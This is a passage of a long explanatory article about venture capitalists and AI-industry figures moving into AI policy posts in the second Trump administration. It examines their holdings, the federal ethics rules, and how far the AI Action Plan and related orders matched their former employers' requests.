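# The revolving door between venture capital and AI policy posts in the second Trump administration

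## Who moved, from where, and into which posts

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between an industry and the government posts that make policy for it. People who use the phrase usually also have in mind regulatory capture, in which public policy serves the industry it governs at the public's expense. Anyone can establish a revolving door from a CV, but a CV can only raise the suspicion of capture. Establishing capture requires evidence of what the policy does and whom it serves.

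Shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Axios' *Silicon Valley is coming to Washington D.C* reported that he had named several venture capitalists and technology executives, especially to posts that could affect investment returns. It predicted that Silicon Valley would influence Washington as Wall Street once had. Two of the newcomers, Sriram Krishnan and Scott Kupor, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and sells AI systems to governments. Dean Ball joined a few months later from a think tank.

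### Why AI rules matter to a venture firm

A venture firm pools money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments and buys stakes in young companies. Most return little, so the profit comes from the few that list on a stock exchange or sell themselves to a larger company. The firm's partners keep a share of that profit, known as carried interest. a16z started in 2009 with a fund of $300 million. By 2025 it had 600 employees and managed more than $45 billion, according to Scott Kupor's prepared Senate testimony, *Opening Statement For the Nomination of Scott Kupor* (2025).

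Regulation can reduce those profits in at least two ways. Testing and reporting duties cost money, which is harder on a start-up with no compliance department than on Google. Merger enforcement can also block the sale to a larger company that would have paid the investors back. Both concerns appear in the Washington Post's reporting on Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder. *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader*, by Zakrzewski and Alemany, described how Andreessen and his peers pressed Trump to revoke President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required companies to test the safety of their systems and report the results to the government. They also wanted less antitrust scrutiny of technology deals and fewer cases against cryptocurrency firms. Andreessen had said on podcasts that he feared the Biden administration's crackdown on cryptocurrency and other technologies endangered his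 portfolio. So his critics did not invent the financial motive, though having one does not make him wrong.

### Four careers

Krishnan comes closest to a textbook case. He moved from India to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft, then held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, and became a general partner at a16z in late 2020, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). In 2023 he went to London to open the firm's first European office, which focused on cryptocurrency startups. On 22 December 2024 Trump named him senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and, in the same batch of announcements, named Kratsios its director, according to Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024). Krishnan later took on a position at the National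 Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, according to Axios' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. He left the White House at the end of June 2026.

An adviser in that position has no legal power to issue a rule or block a product. His influence lies in drafting and persuading. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of such appointments, reports in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Krishnan helped draft a framework of AI legislation for Congress, an executive order directing the government to challenge state AI laws, and the AI Action Plan. This work gave him a great deal of influence over what the government wanted, but legal force came from other officials. When the administration imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios'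 *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

Kupor worked for Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at their earlier company, Loudcloud, before becoming the first employee of their venture firm, a16z, in 2009. He rose to managing partner and also chaired the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body. In December 2024, Trump nominated him to direct the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring and workforce policy for the federal civil service. The Senate confirmed him in July 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Scott Kupor Confirmed as New OPM Chief*), and he took the oath on 14 July, according to OPM. He still held the post in November 2026.

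In *Nomination of Scott Kupor and Eric M. Ueland* (2025), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript of the confirmation hearing, Senator Rand Paul said that Kupor's post at OPM and a senior budget post together steer hiring policy, benefits, performance metrics and the size of the civil service. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalist Up for Federal HR Job Says He Can’t Cut Staff* (2025) reported that Kupor told the senators OPM can "provide guidance" on cutting staff but has no authority to fire other agencies' employees. That limit was in dispute at the time because a California judge had found in March that OPM had illegally ordered agencies to dismiss probationary workers. Kupor had no part in that order because the Senate had not yet confirmed him. OPM writes no rules for AI companies, and Kupor's connection to AI is through recruitment, above all Tech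 Force, a programme that places technologists in agencies for about two years with private companies as partners. It had hired about 500 engineers by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

Kratsios has moved from the private sector into government twice. In his Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire, he listed a politics degree from Princeton, several years in finance and compliance at the hedge fund Clarium Capital, and three years as chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm. He joined the first Trump White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer of the United States and became chief technology officer in 2019. From 2020 he was also acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, with a budget of more than $60 billion. He joined Scale AI in 2021, within months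 of leaving office, and oversaw its business strategy, public-sector sales and dealings with governments. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director in March 2025 by 74 to 25.

In the questionnaire, Kratsios twice gave 17 January 2024 as the end of his employment at Scale, while his job list and CV have 2025. The earlier year is probably a slip, since the inauguration was on 20 January 2025, and he was probably still a Scale executive when Trump picked him. The committee also asked for any activity in the past ten years meant to influence legislation or public policy. He answered "None", although he said on the attached CV that he oversaw Scale's "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers". He may have read the question as covering only lobbying for clients.

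OSTP advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across agencies, but it cannot license AI models or fine their makers. In his answers to the committee, Kratsios described the job as setting priorities for federal research money, coordinating agencies, and giving the president "independent, expert judgment". A director can still do a lot to shape policy. During the first term, in a more junior position at OSTP, Kratsios worked on the government's regulatory principles for AI and on what he called a historic doubling of federal AI and quantum research funding.

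Ball is the exception, because he had written about AI regulation but had not invested in the companies it would affect. He came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and advised OSTP on AI policy from April to August 2025, while the office was preparing the AI Action Plan. He entered the industry only after his government post, when he joined OpenAI.

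The revolving-door label fits these four people unevenly. Krishnan went from investing in technology companies to advising on the rules for them. Kratsios came from an AI company, but he had already spent four years in government, most of it in the office he now runs. Kupor has the strongest ties to venture capital and the post furthest from AI regulation. Axios nonetheless thought he might be the most powerful of the new arrivals, because his agency shapes the workforce of all the other agencies. The label does not apply to Ball. A count of "tech appointees" that treats the four as equivalent will overstate the industry ties of some and understate those of others.

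### How they got the jobs

Andreessen first met Trump in the summer of 2024, over dinner at Trump's golf club in New Jersey. After the election, Andreessen became an informal recruiter. Three people familiar with the matter told Zakrzewski and Alemany that he was finding and interviewing candidates for posts across the administration, and another source said his advice extended to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The reporters counted at least ten picks for key roles with professional ties to Andreessen, Elon Musk or Thiel. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, but Andreessen had himself talked on podcasts about interviewing candidates.

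Kupor has given the fullest account of how the recruiting worked. He told Axios in *Trump's OPM director* (2025) that he sent a Slack message in the summer of 2024 saying he would be happy to serve if Trump won and something interesting came up. He assumed the message had vanished. Then the Trump team put out a general call to the technology world, and Andreessen phoned to offer to pass his name to Lutnick, who was running the transition. Kupor flew to New York, where Lutnick showed him a list of several jobs. After the election he spent time in West Palm Beach, ending with a meeting with Trump in December. They also discussed a job at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that regulates investment firms. Kupor preferred OPM, though "to be blunt, I didn't really know much about OPM beforehand."

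By that account, Kupor volunteered and his boss helped him get in. It is not evidence that the firm placed him where he would be most useful to it. A firm with that plan would presumably have wanted him at the securities regulator.

Krishnan later revealed that he had been recruited by David Sacks, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks, the founder of another venture firm, Craft Ventures, was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. The two had worked together at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022, a purchase that a16z helped to finance, with Krishnan acting as the firm's emissary. Krishnan announced in November 2024 that he would leave a16z at the end of the year, and Axios reported that this was before Trump had offered either man a job. Kratsios was already known to Trump. "He has Trump's confidence," one observer told TechTarget, pointing out that Kratsios had stayed for all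 four years of the first term. Axios (2024) noted that he had originally come to that White House from Thiel's circle.

### What critics infer

Every president fills government posts through personal networks, so this kind of recruitment does not establish the critics' case by itself. Critics also draw three inferences from it, often together: that the official has a financial stake in the outcome, shares the industry's outlook, and hopes for a job in the industry afterwards.

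A financial stake is the easiest tie to document and the one that ethics law mainly addresses. Kupor, for example, gave up his management role at a16z but kept passive stakes in nearly 40 of its funds, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked for an investigation into his interest in a Tech Force partner (*IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*). An official can, at least in principle, resolve this kind of conflict by selling the stake.

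A person who has spent years funding start-ups may sincerely believe that regulation is mostly an obstacle, and selling their investments won't change that belief. One person familiar with the transition's plans told Zakrzewski and Alemany that the new appointees would be "scattered around all over the place and have their marching orders". That is a single anonymous remark, and appointees who already agree may not need orders. Krishnan still held that the government should "let Silicon Valley cook" in a July 2026 interview, Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a month after he had left office. But Ball brought a market-friendly view of AI policy from a research centre, with no venture fund behind it, so the outlook alone does not prove the industry's influence.

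The hope of a future job can influence an official who has no holdings or background in the industry. If he expects to look for work in two years, he has a reason not to offend likely employers, though he may never put the thought into words. Of the three inferences, this is the only one that could apply strongly to Ball. It is also the hardest to test, because an official who was simply good at his work would be just as likely to get a later job.

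### What the appointees say for themselves

Defenders of such hiring start with expertise. A technology investor told Zakrzewski and Alemany that people from the industry "know how the sausage gets made." Krishnan's best evidence is an anecdote about his first day, told in the Law, disrupted interview. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that alarmed Washington, and the White House called him in on a guest pass, hours before he was sworn in, to explain what it was and why it was doing so well. According to the programme notes for No Priors' *America’s Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan*, he had no previous interest in policy and joined after seeing a gap in AI knowledge at senior levels of government.

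The need was real, but Krishnan takes the argument further than the anecdote supports. Discussing a proposal for AI developers to set their own standards, he said the industry "is best positioned" to do it because it has the talent, the computing power and the skills. Knowing how a model works qualifies someone to explain it to a president, but it does not settle whether the companies that sell models should also write the standards for them.

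Kratsios made a more careful case when the Senate Commerce Committee asked what qualified him. He began with his four years at OSTP and his time at the Pentagon, and only then turned to his work at Scale, which he said made him "uniquely" able to "bridge the gap between government and industry". Some people with little stake in the industry's success were content with the choice. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, said in its *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024) that it looked forward to working with him. But the strongest part of his answer is his government record, which does little to justify hiring from AI companies in general.

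Kupor presented himself as an experienced manager and did not claim to know AI or the civil service. He told senators that "the fundamentals of organizational design are the same" in companies, charities and government. He had led teams of five and of 1,300, and had laid off nearly 80% of Loudcloud's staff when the dot-com boom collapsed. This experience is relevant for someone about to shrink a workforce, but many people outside venture capital also have it.

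Some appointees were also willing to give up income to serve, leaving lucrative jobs for government pay. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that Krishnan called his time in government "the privilege of a lifetime" when he announced his departure. But he had already decided to leave a16z before any offer came. Kupor's sacrifice is clearer because he gave up a managing partnership he could otherwise have kept, though the stakes he retained reduced his loss.

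The last defence is that voters elect a president, who may surround himself with people who share his aims. Kupor told the senators that his reasons for serving "fully align with the broader goals of the Trump Administration", and Kratsios offered his understanding of how to support "the President's science and technology agenda". This is a strong reply to the complaint about a shared outlook, because a president who wants lighter regulation of AI has no duty to hire people who oppose it. It is a weaker reply to the other two complaints, since no voter chose an adviser's shareholdings or his next employer. The Senate can ask about such things, and it asked Kratsios and Kupor. The 74 votes for Kratsios included at least 21 from outside the Republican party. Krishnan and Ball, who both worked directly on AI policy, held posts that require no hearing or vote.

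## What they owned and what the ethics rules required

Federal ethics law first requires officials to disclose what they own, on a public or confidential form. A nominee who needs Senate confirmation also signs an ethics agreement, a written promise of what to sell, which positions to resign and which matters to stay out of. Selling an asset (divestiture) permanently removes the conflict of interest it creates. An official who keeps the asset must stay out of government matters that affect it (recusal) unless given written permission to work on them (an ethics waiver).

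### The criminal conflict rule

These safeguards exist largely to keep officials from breaking a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which he knows he or his spouse has a financial interest. *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026), a complaint by the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), sets out the regulations that explain this wording. Under them, supervising a subordinate who handles the matter counts as taking part. An official can also break the rule without deciding the outcome, if his role was more than clerical.

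A matter is "particular" if it focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A contract award or an investigation of one company qualifies. A general rule can qualify too, if only one industry has to follow it. A safety regulation for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but one for every employer in the country is not, because it affects too large and varied a group.

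AI policy falls on both sides of that line. A testing requirement for the developers of the largest models would affect a handful of companies, and an official with shares in one of them would have to stay out of it. But a national strategy that covers power plants, research grants, exports and job training reaches most of the economy. An official who held AI shares could probably help write one without committing a crime, even if the shares rose on the day it came out. The rule is narrow because nearly every official owns a house or a pension that broad policy affects, and a stricter rule would leave few people able to work on such policy. As a result, the statute is weakest on the kind of work that presidential advisers mostly do.

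Under a second, non-criminal rule, an official should stay out of a matter with named parties if a reasonable person would question his impartiality. Any such matter involving an employer he left within the past year raises that question automatically. President Biden's appointees had to sign a pledge that extended the period to two years. Trump rescinded the order behind that pledge on his first day back in office, according to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica.

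### Kratsios and Scale AI

Kratsios had a large stake in Scale AI. ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, which reproduces his nominee disclosure, lists vested Scale options worth between $1 million and $5 million. (The forms require only ranges.) It separately lists Scale shares in the same range, along with capital gains of $1 million to $5 million. Scale had also paid him $751,000 in salary and bonus. He forfeited his unvested options when he left the company, but he had seven years to exercise the vested ones, long enough for his actions at OSTP to affect their value.

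Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that, if confirmed, he would sell all his Scale assets and his bitcoin and ether, and would follow the recusals in his ethics agreement. He appears to have kept the promise to sell. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026) listed no Scale shares or options and no cryptocurrency. All that remained from Scale was $21,953 in pay, a retirement account invested in an index fund, and a health savings account holding cash. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which reviews officials' disclosures and ethics agreements, certified the report in July 2026.

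It is harder to establish when Kratsios sold. Ethics agreements normally allow about three months from confirmation. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Michael Kratsios Confirmed as OSTP Director*), so his deadline would have been in late June. In mid-June, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, valuing the company at about $29 billion, roughly twice the figure Kratsios had given the senators. The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July. If he met the deadline, he sold before the plan came out, possibly while his office was still working on it, and either before or after the Meta deal.

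The public records do not give a date for any sale of Kratsios's Scale stock, bitcoin or ether. ProPublica's table of trades, which combines his annual and periodic reports, lists dozens of trades in index funds but no sale of those three assets. Kratsios entered "None" under transactions in his 2026 report.

The table lists a purchase on 18 August 2025 of between $1 million and $5 million of an S&P 500 index fund, for which he may have used proceeds from the sale. His largest bank balance also moved from the $1–5 million range to the $5–25 million range between the two reports. An official who sells to satisfy an ethics agreement can postpone the capital gains tax if OGE certifies the sale and the official reinvests the proceeds in a diversified fund within 60 days. If the August purchase was such a reinvestment, he sold no earlier than about 20 June, after Meta's offer had raised the price.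 But this is a guess from a single purchase, and the money could have come from elsewhere.

A late-June sale would not have been improper, since the agreement gave him until then. The date still matters because, until he sold, § 208 barred him from any particular matter that affected Scale, including rules aimed only at companies like it. After the sale, only the appearance rule limited his work involving his former employer, and that rule would not have kept him from working on a national AI strategy at any point.

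The one-year period under the appearance rule ran from the day Kratsios left Scale, but his filings give three different dates for his departure. On both disclosure forms, he gave 17 January 2021 as the end of his employment, two months before the start date on the same forms. The list of positions on each form has the correct date, January 2025, and his Senate questionnaire has January 2024. The period therefore lasted until January 2026, but it would have expired before he took office if the questionnaire's date had been right. There is no sign that he relied on a wrong date, but OGE certified the 2026 report with the 2021 date still in it.

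Kratsios still has some exposure to AI through his index funds, since technology companies make up a large part of the S&P 500. The rules reasonably exempt diversified funds because a single policy decision is unlikely to affect their value much. Judging by the forms, the safeguards worked best in his case, though the public can't check the timing.

### Kupor's funds

Kupor's holdings were harder to unwind than a stake in one company. In April 2025, *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards* (Mathews, 2025) described Kupor's letter to OPM's ethics official. He had stepped down as a managing member of 32 a16z funds and would remain a passive investor in 38 others. He would also sell his positions in Microsoft, Apple, Adobe, Amazon, Lockheed Martin and other companies, and resign from the boards of several a16z companies, including Formation Bio, which uses AI to speed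 up drug development. He would forfeit any carried interest that had not vested by his appointment.

That forfeiture was a real cost, though he presumably kept whatever had already vested. After giving up the management seats, he could no longer choose the funds' investments, but a passive investor still gains when a fund's companies do well. Section 208 applies to anyone with a financial interest, whether or not he controls the investment, so the safeguard for the 38 funds was recusal.

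This arrangement was defensible in April 2025, because stakes in venture funds are difficult to sell when most of the companies in them are private, and OPM had little to do with start-ups. Eight months later OPM launched Tech Force with about 25 technology companies as partners, which made its director's investments much more relevant to the agency's work.

### The Robinhood affair

Kupor promoted the programme in December 2025 on TBPN, a technology news show. He said OPM was working with "the tech companies that you all know and love" and named seven of them, including Robinhood, the share-trading platform. He did not mention his large investment in it. NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026) revealed this the following July, after he reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million on 18 June. The stock closed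 that day at $108.15, up from a low of $65.16 in March. Also on 18 June, he sold between $3 million and $12 million of stock in Okta, an identity-verification company and federal contractor.

OPM's spokeswoman, McLaurine Pinover, replied that Kupor had agreed to every sale and recusal that OGE proposed before his hearing. She said OGE had not suggested selling either stock "since OPM has no financial relationship with either company." OGE declined to comment.

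Pinover's reply explains why Kupor still owned the shares, but not why he took part in promoting a partnership with the company. OGE reviewed his holdings months before Tech Force launched and could hardly have weighed a conflict with a programme OPM had not yet announced. CREW concedes that the ethics agreement did not require him to sell his Robinhood shares, but the agreement acknowledged his general duty to stay out of matters that affected the holdings he kept.

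Walter Shaub, who directed OGE from 2013 to 2017, told NOTUS that "letting presidential appointees play the market is a recipe for disaster", because the public can't tell which decisions officials make for their own profit. He was criticizing trading by Trump's appointees in general, and the criticism fits Kupor only loosely, because ethics officials normally want appointees to sell. The better criticism of Kupor is that he sold six months after the interview rather than before it.

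On 21 August 2026 CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor had broken § 208 or the appearance rule. Choosing named companies as partners looks like a particular matter. But to have committed a crime under § 208, Kupor would also have to have played a substantial part in a decision about Robinhood, and praising the company after its selection may not be enough. The decision would also need a direct and predictable effect on Robinhood's finances. Partner companies provide training and mentors, nominate employees for stints in government, and promise to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs. This may help them recruit, but it seems unlikely to move the share price of a company as large as Robinhood, and nobody has produced evidence that it did.

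The appearance rule fits the facts better. A reasonable person could well ask why an agency head was praising a company in which he held a seven-figure stake. Kupor could have avoided this by selling his stake before the launch or by having a deputy handle matters involving Robinhood.

CREW also wants to know whether anyone at OPM reviewed his investments again after Tech Force began, and whether he held stock in other partners. Both questions are fair, because an ethics agreement reflects what an agency does at the time of the nomination, and OPM had since taken on a new kind of work. a16z was also an early investor in Coinbase and Databricks, two of the other partners Kupor named on the show. But the complaint is a request for an investigation and does not establish that he broke the law.

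### What the public can't see: Krishnan and Ball

No public disclosure of Krishnan's holdings has surfaced. The Revolving Door Project's profile of him cites none, though the group would have had good reason to use one. As a former general partner of a16z, he probably had some carried interest in its funds, which he may have sold, forfeited or kept.

The filing rules probably explain this. Senate-confirmed officials file public reports, but most other staff do so only if their pay exceeds a threshold, which was roughly $150,000 a year in 2025. Lower-paid staff whose work could create a conflict file a confidential form only for ethics officials. Pay is a poor guide to influence, because an adviser on a modest salary can draft a president's AI policy.

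*Ethics Program Inspection Report* (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, 2025) lists seven public filers at OSTP, including its director, and 128 confidential filers. It also records that between January 2024 and July 2025, no OSTP official outside the Senate-confirmed posts had to file the public report due from new entrants within 30 days. Krishnan and Ball both joined in that period, so if OSTP was responsible for their paperwork, neither had to file publicly on arrival. The list of White House Office staff that the White House (2025) sent to Congress that July includes neither man, which is consistent with OSTP having been responsible. But one of them may have been formally employed elsewhere and filed there.

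The inspection is also the best independent evidence that confidential filing can work. In the 2024 reports, from the Biden administration's last year, OGE found that about a third of the filings it sampled were late and that two new employees had conflicts that OSTP should have dealt with. Of the 30 reports it examined for 2025, all 15 from new entrants and 13 of the 15 annual ones were on time, and OGE found no unaddressed conflicts.

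OGE named no filers, though, so it is unclear whether the reports included Krishnan's and Ball's. An inspector reading a form can also check only what the filer put on it and how the office responded, so he can't easily tell whether someone who promised to stay out of a discussion did.

Public filing lets journalists and rivals look for what ethics officials missed. The news outlet NOTUS compared two versions of the disclosure by Vince Haley, who directed the Domestic Policy Council. The version on the White House website omitted some of his business clients and his $245,675 salary from Trump's campaign. Those details became public about seven months later, when OGE released an updated version.

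That second check depends on ethics officials and on access to ethics documents, and both were scarce in 2025. The number of White House ethics officials fell from 18 in 2024 to four in 2025, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter ethics rules. In a letter to OGE, the Campaign Legal Center (2025) said it had asked ten agencies for ethics documents on 117 officials and that most of its requests had gone unanswered. OSTP had two full-time ethics officials for its 135 filers. The public therefore has to trust that the safeguards worked for Krishnan and Ball, though none of this shows that either had a conflict.

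### Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, who recruited Krishnan, used the last of the safeguards, the waiver. He worked part-time for the White House and remained a partner at Craft Ventures. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), concerns his March 2025 waiver for cryptocurrency policy. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, and the White House reasoned that the remainder, under 3.8% of his investments, was too small a share to affect his integrity. For a billionaire, that share could still be worth tens of millions of dollars. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers".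 Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had "cost me a lot of money", and that OGE had approved his waivers. The crypto waiver only partly supports that last claim, because it records that the White House consulted OGE but made the decision itself.

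## Whether policy served their former employers

An official's shares in a company give him a reason to help it. To see whether he did, we have to look at the policies. The AI Action Plan is the best one to examine because companies had put their requests in writing before it came out. In January 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to produce the plan within 180 days. OSTP asked for public comments and published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted these by outlook in *The People Have Spoken*. The plan came out on 23 July. It has no legal force, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out, but Trump signed three orders alongside it that bind federal agencies. They covered "woke AI", permits for data centres, and AI exports.

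### Who worked on what

The plan's official authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, according to *America's AI Action Plan*, Ball's release-day post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball was the main staff drafter, and Krishnan helped. Other agencies commented on the drafts, and Ball wrote that the document would have been "far weaker" without them. Because so many people contributed, nobody can tell from the text alone which passages came from Krishnan or Kratsios.

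Kupor took his oath nine days before the plan was published and probably had no influence on it. The plan gives OPM only a small role, advising on a scheme to lend AI specialists between agencies.

The Revolving Door Project reports that Krishnan also helped draft the December 2025 order against state AI laws and attended its signing in the Oval Office. In 2026, Kratsios's office released the National AI Policy Framework, the legislative proposals he worked on. Ball had left government before either document came out.

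### The critics' case

Critics say the industry got the policies it had lobbied for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 other organisations, arguing that "Big Tech interests" had written the official one. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, told Fortune (2025) that the coalition expected a plan "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Both statements were predictions based on who was writing the official plan, made before it was published and its text could be compared with anyone's requests.

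The launch event did not reassure them. The hosts of *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, explained the plan to the audience and interviewed Kratsios, Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Fortune (2025).

### The requests beside the plan

a16z published a summary of its submission in March 2025, written by Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. Scale AI published one too. A useful control is the submission from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) (ARI), a non-profit that wants stronger safeguards on AI and made 26 recommendations. If the plan gave the two companies much of what they wanted and ARI very little, the critics would have a stronger case. The table sets the main requests beside the plan's full text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

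| Request | Who made it | In the final plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government, rather than states, to lead on regulating AI models | a16z | Partly: pressure on states through funding, but no override of their laws |
| No rules on how companies develop models | a16z | Yes |
| Confirmation that copyright law lets developers train on protected works | a16z | No |
| A National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups computing power and data | a16z | No, but more support for an existing programme with a similar purpose |
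| Support for open-source models | a16z | Yes |
| A review of existing export controls before any new ones | Scale AI | No: new controls on parts for chip-making equipment |
| Better enforcement of existing export controls | Scale AI | Yes |
| Help for allies to obtain American AI | Scale AI | Yes |
| Faster adoption of AI by government | Scale AI | Yes |
| Government testing of advanced models for national security risks | ARI | Yes |
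| Stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA | ARI | Yes |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | ARI | Yes |
| Safeguards against bioweapons as a condition of government contracts | ARI | No |
| Identity checks on customers who rent computing power | ARI | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | ARI | No |
| Training for workers | All three | Yes |

Both companies did well, but so did ARI. The plan contains about eight of ARI's 26 recommendations in recognisable form and parts of about five more, though another reader could count differently. Counting wins therefore doesn't distinguish the companies with former staff in the White House from ARI.

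ARI's recommendations mostly failed when they would have put new duties on AI companies. Most of those that made it into the plan give the government something to do, such as testing models or training workers. ARI wanted the government to use its contracts to demand safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The plan instead makes contracts for large language models conditional on the models being "free from top-down ideological bias". The DNA screening rule does impose an obligation, but it falls on research institutions and their suppliers.

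On one point the administration went further than a16z had publicly asked. Ramaswamy and his co-authors argued that the country didn't need rules on model development because it could enforce existing laws, including those on consumer protection and fraud. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the main enforcers of consumer protection law. The plan orders a review of the commission's investigations begun under Biden and directs officials to seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". This weakens the safeguard that a16z had offered as the alternative to new rules. It is good evidence that the plan favoured AI companies in general, but not that a16z dictated the text.

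### What almost everyone wanted

Several of the matches in the table are weak evidence of influence because so many organisations made the same requests. IAPP compared the plan with comments from some 755 organisations and found widespread support for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. Just Security reviewed prominent submissions and found complaints about slow AI adoption by federal agencies in most of them. Scale sells AI to those agencies and would profit from faster adoption, but many others asked for it too. Open-source models also had support from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that wanted tighter limits on the government's own use of AI.

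IAPP also identified three common requests that the plan left out: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The lack of copyright guidance disappointed both sides. a16z, OpenAI and Google wanted protection for training on copyrighted work, while nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about infringement. The lack of a privacy law and guardrails mainly disappointed people who wanted more regulation, which fits the pattern in ARI's results.

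Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), published two days after the plan itself, says many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" the company's recommendations. It lists three priorities from Scale's March submission, Promote, Unleash and Innovate, but omits the fourth, Protect. Under Protect, Scale had asked for a review before any new export controls, a request the administration had not followed.

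Anthropic made almost the same claim, saying in a statement reproduced in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Carvão and colleagues had found that venture firms strongly favoured rapid development with little regulation, while Anthropic was a notable exception in an industry that mostly did not argue for safety measures. None of the four officials came from Anthropic. Companies with such different aims all claimed success, and every company had an incentive to flatter the administration, so their claims are weak evidence of who had influence.

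### State laws and the 2026 framework

The critics' best example is preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. a16z has spent years arguing for start-ups' interests in Washington under the name "Little Tech", and warned that a patchwork of state laws could "cripple" such companies. The July plan only partly adopted preemption. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but the government was not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

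The December order went much further by directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. Krishnan, a former a16z partner who helped draft it, said it would protect companies from "onerous state laws". The order was close to what a16z had publicly sought. None of the other three officials has so direct a link between his work and a former employer's request.

But preemption had powerful supporters besides a16z. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, had all asked for it in their submissions. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) reports that Huang urged lawmakers to oppose state regulation the week before Trump signed the order. The White House had also backed an earlier, failed attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Krishnan may have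 affected the order's wording or timing, but the administration would probably have pursued preemption without him.

A president can't cancel state laws by executive order. He can sue or withhold some funds, but a general override needs Congress, and the 2026 framework was meant to supply the content of such a law. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also asked Congress for a national framework and promised protection for "individuals and families" alongside innovation. The Revolving Door Project objects that the administration's framework puts similarly reassuring headings over provisions that would make it harder for communities to resist data centres. That criticism is fair if the provisions work as the group expects, but it concerns whom the framework helps and doesn't establish whether a16z's former partner was the reason.

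### Scale AI's contracts

Scale AI won seven Defense Department contracts worth a total of $12.3 million between the start of Trump's second term and July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group doesn't specify whether the total is money already committed or the maximum value of the contracts, and the two can differ widely. Taken at face value, the sum is small for a company that Meta's investment had valued at about $29 billion.

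The armed forces were already Scale's customers when Kratsios worked there, and the Pentagon, not OSTP, awards these contracts. The contracts would count against him only if there were some sign that he intervened or that Scale began to win more than its competitors after he took office. A contract total for one company under one administration can't show either.

Scale also lobbied steadily, spending $340,000 in 2021, the year Kratsios joined, $1.17 million in 2022 and $860,000 in each of the next two years, by the group's figures. Much of the lobbying concerned the annual defence policy bill. Given his job there, Kratsios probably knew what the company wanted from governments. The spending shows that Scale could already seek contracts through lobbying before any of its executives joined the second Trump administration.

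The Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI models on the Energy Department's scientific data, links Kratsios's policy work to Scale more directly. Kratsios helped introduce it in November 2025, and Scale joined its consortium of private partners, FedScoop reported. However, the consortium includes many other technology companies, and the Energy Department runs it.

### Other explanations

A policy can match a company's wishes for reasons unrelated to the company. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that such a match does not by itself establish capture. In this case there are at least three other explanations.

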